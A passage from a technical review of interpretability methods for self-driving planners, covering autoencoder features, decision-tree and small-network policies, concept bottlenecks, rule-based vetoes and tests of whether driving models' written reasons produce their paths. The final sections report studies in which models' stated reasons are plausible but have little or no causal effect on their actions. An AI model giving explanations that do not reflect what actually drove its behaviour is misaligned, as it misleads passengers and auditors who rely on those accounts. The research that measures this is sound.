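| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
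| Traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The gain is large and required no retraining. The score is 0.069 higher than even the original planner's. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative, with moderate paths that keep to the lane replacing risky ones that make more progress. The score favours this trade because staying on the road is one of its gates and progress is not.

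The result is weaker evidence that they had found and removed a specific fault. They don't report what happens when three other features are zeroed. The largest autoencoder gained 0.028 over the original planner without any intervention, so some of the improvement could come from changes to the scores that happened to help. They also don't say what the three features represent, so an engineer would know that the planner does better without them, but not what it had been getting wrong.

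### What the single-camera planner's features represent

Gagvani and colleagues placed their autoencoders earlier in the decision step, on the planning query that their single-camera planner uses to generate and score 50 candidate paths. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the four blocks that update the query, and mostly studied the one for the last block. Each autoencoder has 384 features, of which up to 24 can be active at once.

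They first looked for features that tend to be active in the same scenes. They excluded features active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes, then linked every pair with a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One corresponded to slow or stationary driving on a straight route, one to fast straight driving, and the other two to left and right turns. The clusters depend somewhat on the threshold, since at 0.20 nearly all the features merge into one. However, a method without a threshold put 94.3% of the features in the same groups.

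Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although neither the autoencoder nor the clustering procedure received that instruction. However, the planner's query starts from the instruction and the car's past motion, so the clusters show that these two inputs are still recognisable after four blocks, not that the planner learned anything about the road. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been that accurate.

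Gagvani and colleagues were aware of this problem and measured how much the features owe to the image. They took 9,000 images and ran the planner on each with all three route instructions and two past motions, one stationary and one at a steady 6 m/s. An analysis of variance then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1 |
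| Past motion | 24.0 |
| Instruction and past motion in combination | 16.9 |
| Image | 14.3 |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5 |

The image has a direct share of 14.3% and plays some part in about a third of the variation. The planner therefore combines the image with its other inputs, but about two thirds of the variation doesn't depend on the image. These shares don't measure importance for driving, since a feature for red lights may vary little over a whole dataset and still decide whether the car stops. The shares also depend on the chosen inputs, which include left-turn instructions on roads where no left turn is possible.

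### Do features that respond to a red light cause braking?

For a more specific test, Gagvani and colleagues used their edited camera images. Of 1,000 scenes, 615 were edited. The main analysis uses four kinds of edit: 193 lights turned from green to red, 95 turned from red to green, 46 added stop signs and 145 added pedestrians. In one example, a red light strongly changed a few features and switched the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the path.

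Some edits went wrong. The image editor put one stop sign in an odd place and also deleted parked cars, and it put a pedestrian on a pavement well away from the car's route. Another stop sign was clear and well drawn but hardly shortened the planned path. That may be a failure of the planner rather than the edit, in which case it is as informative as the successes.

The edits show which features respond to a red light, but not which of them make the car brake. To find out, the researchers raised one feature at a time, decoded the query and let the planner choose again. Some features had a clear and consistent effect. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes they tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations at the highest setting.

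They then compared the two experiments. If the planner brakes for a red light because certain features become active, the features that rise when the light turns red should increase braking when raised by hand. Across the edits that call for stopping, the response and the braking effect had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their sizes correlated at r = 0.172.

This alignment is weak, although Gagvani and colleagues describe it as consistent, positive and moderate. A correlation of 0.172 means that a feature's response to the edit accounts for about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. Anyone who saw a feature rise at a red light and concluded that it was making the car brake would get the direction of its effect wrong in about four cases out of ten, compared with about five for guessing. The claim that a car braked because its red-light feature became active therefore needs to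 be tested by intervening on that feature before anyone believes it.

The planner may still respond to red lights for good reasons. Several features could act together, so that raising one alone does little. The comparison also mixes different scenes, because the researchers generally raised a feature where it was already most active, and those scenes may not contain a traffic light. Activation patching within a pair would be a more direct test. This would involve running the planner on the image with the red light, setting one feature to its value under the green light, and checking whether the braking goes away. Gagvani and colleagues have the image pairs for this but don't report such a test.

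Ordinary driving scenes are no better a guide. For 270 features, the researchers compared the correlation between a feature and an aspect of the plan in unedited scenes with the effect of raising that feature:

| Aspect of the plan | Matching signs (%) | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways displacement | 59.7 | 0.686 |
| Braking | 56.7 | 0.434 |
| Gap between the two best scores | 58.1 | 0.233 |
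| Spread of the candidate paths | 61.5 | 0.231 |
| Curvature | 40.3 | −0.289 |

Features strongly associated with sideways displacement also tend to have strong effects on it. But a feature that usually accompanies sharp bends is more likely to straighten the path than to bend it, although Gagvani and colleagues note that curvature is numerically sensitive.

Adding a small network that uses the features to correct the predicted cost of each candidate path also improved the planner, reducing its average distance from the human path by 3.44%. The same network reduced the distance by 2.74% when given the original query instead of the features, so about 80% of the gain did not need the autoencoder. The rest of the gain suggests that the features make the information easier to use. The improvement comes from the added network, so it doesn't show that the original planner used this information.

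### Labels and closed-loop tests

People decide what each feature means, usually by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally impossible to give every feature a clear meaning. They found several features for a car ahead, which differed by the car's distance, type and colour. Swann and colleagues trained their classifier, which separates general features from memorised ones, on only 30 hand-labelled features, after leaving out the ambiguous ones.

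A label based on when a feature is active can also misdescribe what the feature does. Feature 137, the strongest braking feature in Gagvani and colleagues' planner, belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, whose typical scenes contain less braking than average. Someone might label it "open road" based on those scenes, even though raising it slows the car. One possible explanation is that the feature helps limit speed when the car is going fast, but the experiments don't settle this.

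Neither driving study tested its interventions in closed loop. Gagvani and colleagues compared single plans with recorded drives, and Motzkus and Bernhard relied on NAVSIM scores. In a moving car, the slowdown from a raised braking feature might fade within a second or grow into a stop. Swann and colleagues ran their robot policies in closed loop, and some of the effects lasted through a whole task. When they raised a feature for carrying objects, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to where it should have put the object down.

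## Building policies whose decision rule can be read

Anyone who finds a feature inside a trained network must still interpret it, and may get it wrong. Some researchers avoid this step by designing the decision function d to be simple enough to read, so that the rule itself is the explanation. Their designs differ in how much of the computation from camera input to steering command is readable.

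### Training a decision tree by gradient

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one input with a threshold. For example, a test might check whether the car ahead is less than 20 m away. The answer determines which test comes next, and the last answer leads to a leaf, which specifies the action. A symmetrical tree with 16 leaves has 15 tests, but each decision uses only four of them.

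Neural networks learn by gradient, which requires an output that changes smoothly. A tree's output doesn't, because a small shift in a threshold usually changes nothing and occasionally sends a case to a different leaf. One remedy is a soft tree, in which test i computes

yᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(wᵢ · x − bᵢ))).

Here x is the list of inputs, wᵢ their weights, bᵢ the threshold and α the steepness. yᵢ is the share that goes left, and the tree's output is the average of all its leaves, weighted by the share that reaches each. Gradient-based methods can train such a tree, but people can't read it, because every test mixes all the inputs and every leaf contributes to the action.

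Earlier researchers made the soft tree "crisp" after training. They kept only the largest weight in each test and made the steepness α infinite, so that each test sends everything one way. This can reverse a decision. For example, with weights (2, 1), threshold 1, steepness 1 and inputs (0.3, 3), the soft test computes 0.6 + 3 − 1 = 2.6, so y = 0.93 and nearly everything goes left, but the crisp test computes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so everything goes right.

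*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) does this conversion during training. At every step, the program makes the tree crisp, lets it act, and then computes the gradients as though the hard choices had been soft. The tree that drives afterwards is therefore the one that was rewarded in training. Each test is a single comparison, so the one above becomes "is the first input greater than 0.5?" The leaves can hold short formulas instead of fixed actions. In a tree for a simulated moon landing, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the lander's angle plus 0.2.

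Paleja and colleagues trained these trees with reinforcement learning. In the lane-keeping task, the policy receives 12 numbers about the car and the lane and sets the steering angle. On a simulated multi-lane ring road, it controls one car's acceleration and lane changes to keep the traffic flowing. The table gives the average reward, with the number of parameters in brackets.

| Policy | Lane keeping | Ring road |
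|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 478.2 (69,377) | 1,011.9 (83,458) |
| Small neural network | 467.9 (407) | 1,239.5 (3,266) |
| Tree, crisp during training, two inputs per leaf formula | 458.5 (125) | 1,280.4 (205) |
| Tree, crisp during training, fixed action in each leaf | 374.2 (61) | 1,271.7 (77) |
| Soft tree made crisp after training | −43,526 (61) | 664.5 (77) |
| Tree fitted to the large network's recorded decisions | −359.0 (766) | 503.2 (1,022) |
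| Tree fitted to the large network with DAgger | 395.2 (46) | 1,249.4 (122) |

The soft tree in the fifth row earned 464.7 in lane keeping before it was converted, so the conversion ruined a good policy. The tree whose leaf formulas use two inputs each came within about 4% of the large network in lane keeping and outperformed it on the ring road. Paleja and colleagues report that their trees beat neural networks on the ring road by 33%, but this is an average over networks of three sizes. The advantage over the small network in the table is only about 3%.

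A tree of this size is also easier to verify than a neural network. Checking a property of a tree takes time proportional to the tree's size, while the same problem for neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Paleja and colleagues ran one of their trees on a small physical robot in a 14-car figure-of-eight. They had not yet tested whether people can follow the trees.

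These 2022 results come from tasks far simpler than city driving, and the policies received exact positions and speeds. Given a camera image, a tree could test whether pixel 40,312 is brighter than 0.6, but people couldn't interpret that rule even though they could read it. A useful tree needs a perception system that supplies named quantities, and it can't explain how that system produced them.

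### A tree that drives and a tree that imitates

The last two rows of the table show policy distillation, with the large network as teacher and a tree as student. The tree's tests are the real reasons for the car's actions only if the tree replaces the network, in which case any difference between the two changes how the car drives. If the network keeps driving, the tree only approximates it, and the reasons the tree gives may be false. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), a review, lists no study that had translated an end-to-end driving network entirely into a more readable model.

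A high rate of agreement doesn't make the copy a safe explanation. Suppose a network brakes for red lights and for slow cars ahead, and an engineer compares two fitted trees with it over 10,000 recorded moments:

| Situation | Moments | Tree 1 agrees | Tree 2 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, no red light | 8,000 | 7,700 | 7,500 |
| Slow or stationary car ahead | 1,900 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Red light, empty road | 100 | 0 | 100 |
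| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,300 (93%) |

Tree 1 has no test for the traffic light. It matches the network 95% of the time but is wrong at every red light on an empty road. An engineer who picked the tree with the higher match would conclude that the network ignores traffic lights. Tree 2 matches less often but includes the rule that matters most for safety. If the recordings contained no red lights on empty roads, the comparison couldn't reveal this difference between the trees.

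Errors also accumulate when the tree drives. In the lane-keeping task, the tree fitted to the large network's recorded decisions had 256 leaves and still drove badly. DAgger lets the tree drive, records what the network would do in the situations the tree reaches, and adds those decisions to the tree's training data. This produced a tree with only 16 leaves that scored 395.2. On the ring road, the DAgger tree outperformed the large network it had copied, so it is a good replacement for the network but can hardly be an accurate account of how the network decides.

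The loss function used for distillation also affects how much of the teacher's performance the student keeps. Samadi and colleagues distilled one roundabout policy with three standard loss functions, and the students earned 95%, 86% and 83% of the teacher's reward. They also tested each counterfactual on the teacher, a safeguard that would work for decision trees too.

### Nineteen control neurons

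An older approach keeps a neural network but makes the part that decides very small. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) steered a car with 19 control neurons. These neurons receive 32 input features and produce the steering command through 253 connections. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024) describes them as 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron that sets the steering. The design is loosely based on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Each neuron's speed of response changes with its inputs, so a few neurons can produce fairly complicated behaviour over time.

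The task was lane keeping. An LSTM, a standard network with memory, predicted recorded steering best, but it drove poorly when the researchers disturbed its input. Lechner and colleagues report that the small network was more robust than much larger ones. According to Yuan (2020), the complete system was 63 times smaller than the convolutional network it was compared with.

"Auditable" meant that the researchers could plot the activity of every control neuron along the road and see, for example, which ones became active in left-hand bends. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani as saying that the researchers could identify each cell's role in any driving decision. Such plots show correlations between neurons and the road. Showing what a neuron contributes would require changing its activity and watching how the steering responds, which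 would not take long with only 19 neurons.

The 32 input features have no names. They come from an ordinary convolutional network that processes the camera image. The whole system has 75,000 trainable parameters, while a 19-neuron version in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* has 1,833, so nearly all of the 75,000 are probably in the image network. An auditor could trace a turn of the wheel back through the control neurons to, say, feature 14, but would then have to find out what feature 14 responds to. Heat maps suggested that the image network attended to the kerb and the horizon, but such maps also need to be checked.

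Later work also suggests that a small network isn't necessarily readable. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (2026) compares several kinds of neuron in 19-neuron lane-keeping networks. Neural activity roughly followed the shape of the road in every network, but it was still somewhat scattered for several kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) uses decision trees fitted after training to describe what single neurons in compact policies respond to, so its descriptions have the same weakness as any other fitted tree.

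### Named concepts and what leaks past them

A concept bottleneck model first turns an image x into scores for a list of named concepts, c = g(x), and then computes its output from these scores, y = f(c). If f receives no other input, the image can affect the output only through the concept scores.

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) built such a model with 643 concepts, which are short descriptions of driving scenes. Some came from the language model GPT-3.5 and others from human descriptions of nuScenes scenes. An image encoder turns each frame into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each concept, and the concept's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A transformer takes the scores for a series of frames and predicts the steering angle or the distance to the vehicle ahead.

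The model was tested on recordings, not by driving a car. On mostly motorway scenes, its average distance error was 0.97 m, compared with 3.79 m when an ordinary image network supplied the features and 0.28 m for an older specialised model. Its average steering error was 0.7, much worse than the 0.03 achieved with the ordinary network's features.

Echterhoff and colleagues also showed crowdworkers short videos with the three concepts that most often ranked highest. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct for 94% of the nuScenes videos and 90% of the motorway videos. But individual workers judged all three correct in only 23% and 19% of cases, so an explanation listing the top three concepts would usually contain at least one wrong statement about the scene.

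Even when the concepts are correct, the prediction may not depend on them, because the transformer in this model also receives the car's past speeds, steering angles and distances to the vehicle ahead. If the gap was 30 m a quarter of a second ago, 30 m is an excellent guess for the gap now, whatever the concepts are. The explanation might then cite "a car in the lane ahead" for a prediction that came only from the previous measurements.

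The scores can also carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose "a photo taken at night" scores 0.210 when the car ahead is near and 0.214 when it is far away. Both scores mean "not night" to a person, but f can learn to infer the distance from the difference. With enough scores, nearly everything in the image vector can get through, and the bottleneck barely restricts what f receives. Each score is a weighted sum of the entries in that vector after it has been scaled to length one, and one of the encoders that Echterhoff and colleagues tested produces 512 entries. If the bottleneck uses vectors of that size, 512 sufficiently different descriptions are enough to solve for all the entries, and the model has 643 descriptions.

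The motorway distance error fell to 0.22 m with 100 concepts drawn at random. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many of the 643 concepts were redundant or too fine to recognise in small images. The individual names may also matter little. One could test this by rounding each score to yes or no, or by changing one concept by hand and checking whether the prediction changes as its name implies. Echterhoff and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

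Even a leak-free bottleneck would not make the decision rule readable. It would make the inputs readable, but the function f that maps them to actions is a transformer here. PlanT 2.0 took a readable list of objects as input and still learned the wrong rule about traffic cones.

### Hand-written planners on learned perception

Engineers can instead write the decision step themselves and use a network only for perception. Look connected sixteen such planners to UniAD's frozen perception. Each combines one of four ways of finding a route with one of four ways of choosing the car's motion along it. The simplest way of finding a route ignores obstacles.

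The best combination starts with hybrid A*, a search through positions and headings that the car can reach by short arcs. The search discards any arc on which the car's outline would touch a stationary obstacle. An optimiser then chooses the controls u for the next three seconds:

minimise Σₖ Jₖ, subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),

where xₖ is the car's state at step k and f is a simple model of how a car moves. The cost Jₖ adds up terms for comfort, speed, distance from the route, closeness to other road users and leaving the road. The optimiser starts from several initial guesses, including one that brakes, and returns the cheapest solution without a collision. In the learned cost volume of Zeng and colleagues, a patch of high cost needs an explanation of its own, but here a programmer chose what each cost means. Random search on nuScenes scenes set the weights.

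This planner raised UniAD's average driving score in the HUGSIM simulator from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. The gain depended on what the other cars did:

| Other car in the scenario | UniAD's planner | Best hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the self-driving car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
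| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

The hand-written planner starts more slowly, but that doesn't explain its whole gain. It scored 14.6 points higher in the 110 scenarios where the two planners' early speeds were nearly equal, and only 4.0 points higher where it was much slower.

Its failures are also easier to explain. It gains nothing against cars that steer at it because it relies on UniAD's forecasts, which don't predict the turn. It also leaves the route more often in turns, where UniAD's road masks often miss the branch it should take. Another of the planners scored poorly because its tuned weights made it barely accelerate. In each case, an engineer can identify the input or setting that caused the failure, but explaining why UniAD produced a wrong forecast still requires explaining a neural network.

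The comparison makes hand-written planning look somewhat better than it is. UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which makes it easier to swerve around obstacles.

### Checking a learned planner's paths against stated facts

A readable rule can also be added after a learned planner to reject some of its choices. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Steering* with Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 paths and drives the one with the highest score. They froze the planner, so any change in its driving had to come from the parts they added.

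A separate vision-language model looks at the scene and fills in a fact sheet. The sheet gives the traffic light and its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the free width on each side, the adjacent lanes, the positions and speeds of other road users, and the free distance before the car has to stop. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 21,000 scenes with correct sheets. A hand-written rule then simulates how the car would follow each proposed path and rejects the path if it

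- goes more than 0.5 m beyond the stated free width,
- comes within 0.5 m of a stated road user, assuming that the road user keeps its stated velocity,
- enters an oncoming lane,
- crosses the stop line at a red light, or
- overruns the stated free distance by more than 3 m.

The car takes the highest-scoring path that survives. If none survives, it takes the planner's original choice.

Jain and colleagues compared this rule with two learned components that received the same facts. One was a re-ranker, a network that scores the 32 paths again, and the other was the planner's own output head, retrained with the facts as an extra input. They ran the comparison on navhard, a difficult two-stage NAVSIM test with 225 groups of scenes, on which the frozen planner has an EPDMS score of 41.2 out of 100.

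| How the facts enter | Score | Compared with | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | No check | +2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) |
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | Facts from another scene | +3.5 (1.0 to 5.9) |
| Rule, model's facts | 43.6 | Matched control | +2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Rule, exact facts | 45.6 | No check | +4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) |
| Rule, exact facts | 45.6 | Matched control | +3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |
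| Re-ranker, model's facts | 35.5 | Re-ranker without facts | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.6) |
| Retrained head, model's facts | 39.4 | Retrained head without facts | −1.4 (−3.4 to 0.6) |

The most informative comparison is with the matched control, which changes the path in the same frames as the rule but switches to the planner's next-best path without using any facts. A planner that often fails might benefit from almost any change in those frames, and the control measures that benefit. The rule beats the control by 2.0 points, but the interval just includes zero, so the test doesn't show that the content of the model's facts improved the driving. With exact facts from the map and the annotated road users, the margin is a clear 3.6 points. Correct facts can therefore help, at least on this test, though no car would have such exact facts on the road.

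Neither learned component showed a detectable benefit from the facts. The re-ranker did use them, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of the frames, but the path it chose agreed with the fact sheet only about half the time. Jain and colleagues retrained the head on exact facts but tested it on the model's imperfect ones, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Both components scored below the unmodified planner even without the facts, so a better design might still benefit from them.

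On real images, the language model missed about a third of the red lights, and in one in five scenes where the car had to stop, it described the way as clear. An extra round of training on its most common mistakes made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the rule's gain over using no check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Average accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether the facts are right in the frames where they change the car's path.

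Larger gains came from parts that used no stated facts. A learned path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8. Adding only the limit on free distance brought it to 52.2, a difference within the noise. The same addition lowered the score on navtest, a set of more ordinary scenes, from 90.2 to 88.2. There, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points in scenes where the original planner fails and lowered it by 2.1 in the others. In the hard scenes, however, distances taken from other scenes worked about as well, so the benefit there may come only from stopping earlier.

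### A reason for each veto but not for the plan

Suppose the planner scores path A at 0.9, path B at 0.8 and path C at 0.6. The fact sheet lists a red light with a stop line 15 m ahead. A and B cross the line and C stops before it, so the car takes C. The explanation "the rule rejected A and B because they cross the stop line at a stated red light" is exact, and anyone can check it by deleting the light from the sheet and running the rule again. Reasoning that a driving model produces as part of its own policy is not guaranteed to explain the model's choice exactly.

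If the light was green, the explanation can still be exact, because the rule did reject A over the stated red light, even though that statement was false. Before the extra training, the rule changed the path in 1,221 navhard frames, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40% of them. Jain and colleagues conclude that an auditor can review every change, but some of the stated reasons will be wrong. The explanation is still useful to an accident investigator because it identifies the false statement that led the car to change its path.

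The rule doesn't explain why Drive-JEPA scored A highest, or why it scored C above any other path that stops in time. Those scores still come from the same opaque network. The rule changed the choice in only about a fifth of the 5,912 test frames. In the rest, the car follows the planner's first choice, and the rule shows only that this path conflicted with none of the stated facts, or that every path conflicted with at least one. If the language model misses a red light, the rule can't reject a path for running it, and the log will contain no entry if the car runs it. The same happens with a hazard the sheet has no field for, such as a fallen branch.

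## Whether a driving model's stated reasons produce its actions

In Jain and colleagues' system, one model outputs facts about the scene, and a separate hand-written rule maps them to an action. Newer driving models write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", and then output a path themselves. A passenger could read this reason without needing heat maps or feature labels, but it explains the path only if it helped to produce it. Researchers can test this by changing the reason and checking whether the path changes.

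### From observers' captions to reasons written before the path

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), by Jinkyu Kim, Anna Rohrbach and colleagues, introduced BDD-X, the first large collection of reasons for driving actions. Annotators watched recorded drives and wrote what the car did and why, for example that it slowed because the light ahead was red. They had not driven the cars, so the reasons they gave were outsiders' interpretations.

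Later models answered questions about the scene. The DriveLM dataset links questions about what is there, what will happen next and what the car should do. Wayve built the LINGO models, which comment on a drive in free text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLADriveBench* that DriveLM and the LINGO test set, LingoQA, grade answers against reference answers. A model can therefore do well on either even if its answers have no connection to its driving.

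Vision-language-action models generate their reasons first and plan afterwards. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a well-known model of this kind from Nvidia and the "Chain of Causation" data used to train it. Reasons in earlier datasets were often vague or cited future events the model couldn't have seen. In the new data, each reason is tied to one explicit driving decision and includes only the factors that motivate it. A typical output is "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane." A second network then generates the path, attending to both the image features and the internal vectors computed for that sentence. The sentence can therefore influence the path, but the network may have learned not to use it.

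### Why training rewards plausible reasons

A model learns to write reasons by predicting the reference text one word at a time. The loss is

L = −Σⱼ log p(wⱼ | x, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁),

where x is the model's input and wⱼ the next word of the reference. It is low when the model writes what the annotator wrote. Another part of the training rewards a path close to the human driver's. Neither part requires the path to depend on the reason. If a model brakes because its own speed is already falling, it still gets full marks for writing that it is braking for a pedestrian, as long as the reference mentions the pedestrian.

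The reference reasons may also be reconstructed after the fact. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built the DriveMind dataset from about 50,000 moments of real driving. They gave the language model GPT-4.1 the true positions of surrounding objects and the path the human driver went on to take, and asked it to explain that path. Reviewers checked about 5,000 of the explanations and sent back only two. The explanations are therefore good accounts of why someone might drive that way, but the model wrote them already knowing what the driver did.

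Passengers can't easily tell whether a car's stated reason produced its action. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Robert Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which some of the explanations contained errors. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving ability, although the driving was identical. But people react to a wrong explanation only if they notice the error, and they can't see one when the stated reason fits the scene but had no effect on the car's path.

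### Three ways to test a stated reason

Let r be the written reasons. The path is then τ = d(h, e, r), where h is the network's representation of the scene and e is the ego status, as before. The reasons matter if changing r alone changes τ to match the new reasons. Researchers use three main tests for this.

| Test | Result if the reasons produce the path | Other possible causes of that result |
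|---|---|---|
| Delete the reasons | The path changes, or the driving gets worse | The network reacts to missing text, whatever the text said |
| Replace them with contradictory ones | The path follows the new reasons | Any rewording moves the path a little |
| Remove the named object from the images and run the model again | The reasons and the path both change, and still match | Both respond to the images separately |

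The third test uses a counterfactual scene, in which an object the model cited as a reason is changed or removed. If the model still mentions a truck that has been removed, its stated reason is false. But the test can't show that the reason produced the path, because the edited images could have changed the path directly.

A negative result in the second test also needs careful interpretation. If the inserted text says the road is clear while the cameras show a stopped lorry, a good planner should give the cameras some weight. A planner that ignores false text in that scene might still follow true text in an ambiguous one.

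### DriveMind: planning without reasons or cameras

Song and colleagues trained the same vision-language model on DriveMind in a complete version and in several versions that each left something out. The complete version received camera images and text describing the car's current motion, past path and navigation goal. It wrote reasons and then a path. The table gives planning scores out of 100 over three seconds. In the closed-loop test, other road users did not react to the car.

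| What the model was trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, cameras and all text inputs | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| No reasons | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No reasons and no cameras | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Reasons, but no past path | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Reasons, but no past path or current motion | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| Reasons, but none of the text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the stated reasons made no difference, and neither did removing both the reasons and the cameras. Removing the text inputs lowered the score by 38 points in the open-loop test but by only 13 in the closed-loop test. Any planner would lose some of those points, because a still image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and without the speed a planner can't predict accurately where the car will be in three seconds.

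Song and colleagues conclude that the reasons are a by-product of training and play no causal part in planning. The comparison in the table doesn't establish this by itself, because each row is a different network. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, object that one model can plan well without reasons while another, trained to write them, depends on them. Song and colleagues also ran a test on a single network, to which this objection doesn't apply. They replaced the driving decision in the network's written reasons with an incompatible one from another scene and let it continue. Its scores fell only slightly, from 92.6 to 92.4 in open loop and from 92.4 to 92.2 in closed loop.

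Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene had just as little effect, which limits what DriveMind can show about language. On this test, a network without cameras drives as well as any other by extending its own past motion, much as the planners without language did on nuScenes. Because the score doesn't depend on seeing pedestrians and traffic lights, reasons about them can hardly improve it.

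The attention weights are less clear-cut than Song and colleagues suggest. In the last layer, as the network wrote the path, it gave 27% of its attention to the text inputs, 19% to its own reasons and 2% to the images. They read this as an almost complete disconnection between reasoning and planning. But in the early and middle layers, the reasons received more attention than the text inputs. Attention is also weak evidence of what an output depends on.

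A stronger result comes from what they call a causal probe, which gives the model slightly false information about its own motion. They added a sideways velocity equal to a fraction δ of the car's speed v, and measured how far the end of the planned path moved compared with how far the car would really drift:

RID = ‖p − p̃‖ / (δ · v · T).

Here p and p̃ are the two end points and T is the length of the plan in seconds. If the false velocity were real, a car at 10 m/s with δ = 0.1 would drift 3 m over three seconds. The value would be near zero for a planner that based its direction on the road, and 1 for a planner that relied entirely on the false velocity. The network averaged 2.17 at this setting, so it moved its path about twice as far as the false input warranted.

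They also mirrored the car's past path, so a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides too. In every output they inspected, it contradicted the written reasons, which still correctly supported the original direction.

Reinforcement learning did not help, leaving the complete model's scores at 92.3 and 91.7. However, the rewards covered only position, speed and answer format, not whether the reasons matched the path, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding such a match would fail.

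### Editing the reasons of four driving models

Manalu and colleagues applied the second and third tests to models that other groups had released. AutoVLA writes its reasons first, then its path as a series of action tokens. ORION, the model whose whole plan passes through a single vector, reasons in several rounds of questions and answers. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each write one sentence of reasoning. The tested version of R1 had learned only from examples, while Alpamayo 1.5 had also gone through reinforcement learning.

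For each scene, the researchers let the model write its own reasons, edited them and had it plan again with everything else unchanged. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or changed the decision in one of three ways. A language model could rewrite the decision ("nudge right" became "nudge left"), a template could negate it, or a decision from another scene could take its place. Since any new wording can shift a path slightly, they also made a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

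Δ = D(τ_edited, τ_own) − D(τ_paraphrase, τ_own),

where D is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it 0.3 m, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 m. As a yardstick, they also measured how far the path moves when all the cameras go blank. The table gives averages in metres, over 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from Nvidia's own driving data.

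| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Rewritten decision | Negated decision | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, Nvidia | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
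| Alpamayo 1.5, Nvidia | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION change their driving more when their text is deleted than when its meaning is reversed. Changing the decision in ORION's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing the text did. A researcher who had only deleted the text would have seen a clear effect and might have taken it as evidence that the reasons mattered.

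Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence changed almost nothing, but all three changes of meaning moved the path, by 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak, but that judgement depends on comparing one false sentence, which the cameras contradict, with the loss of all vision. The rewritten decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did, which can be enough to take a car out of its lane. However, D measures only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new sentence implied.

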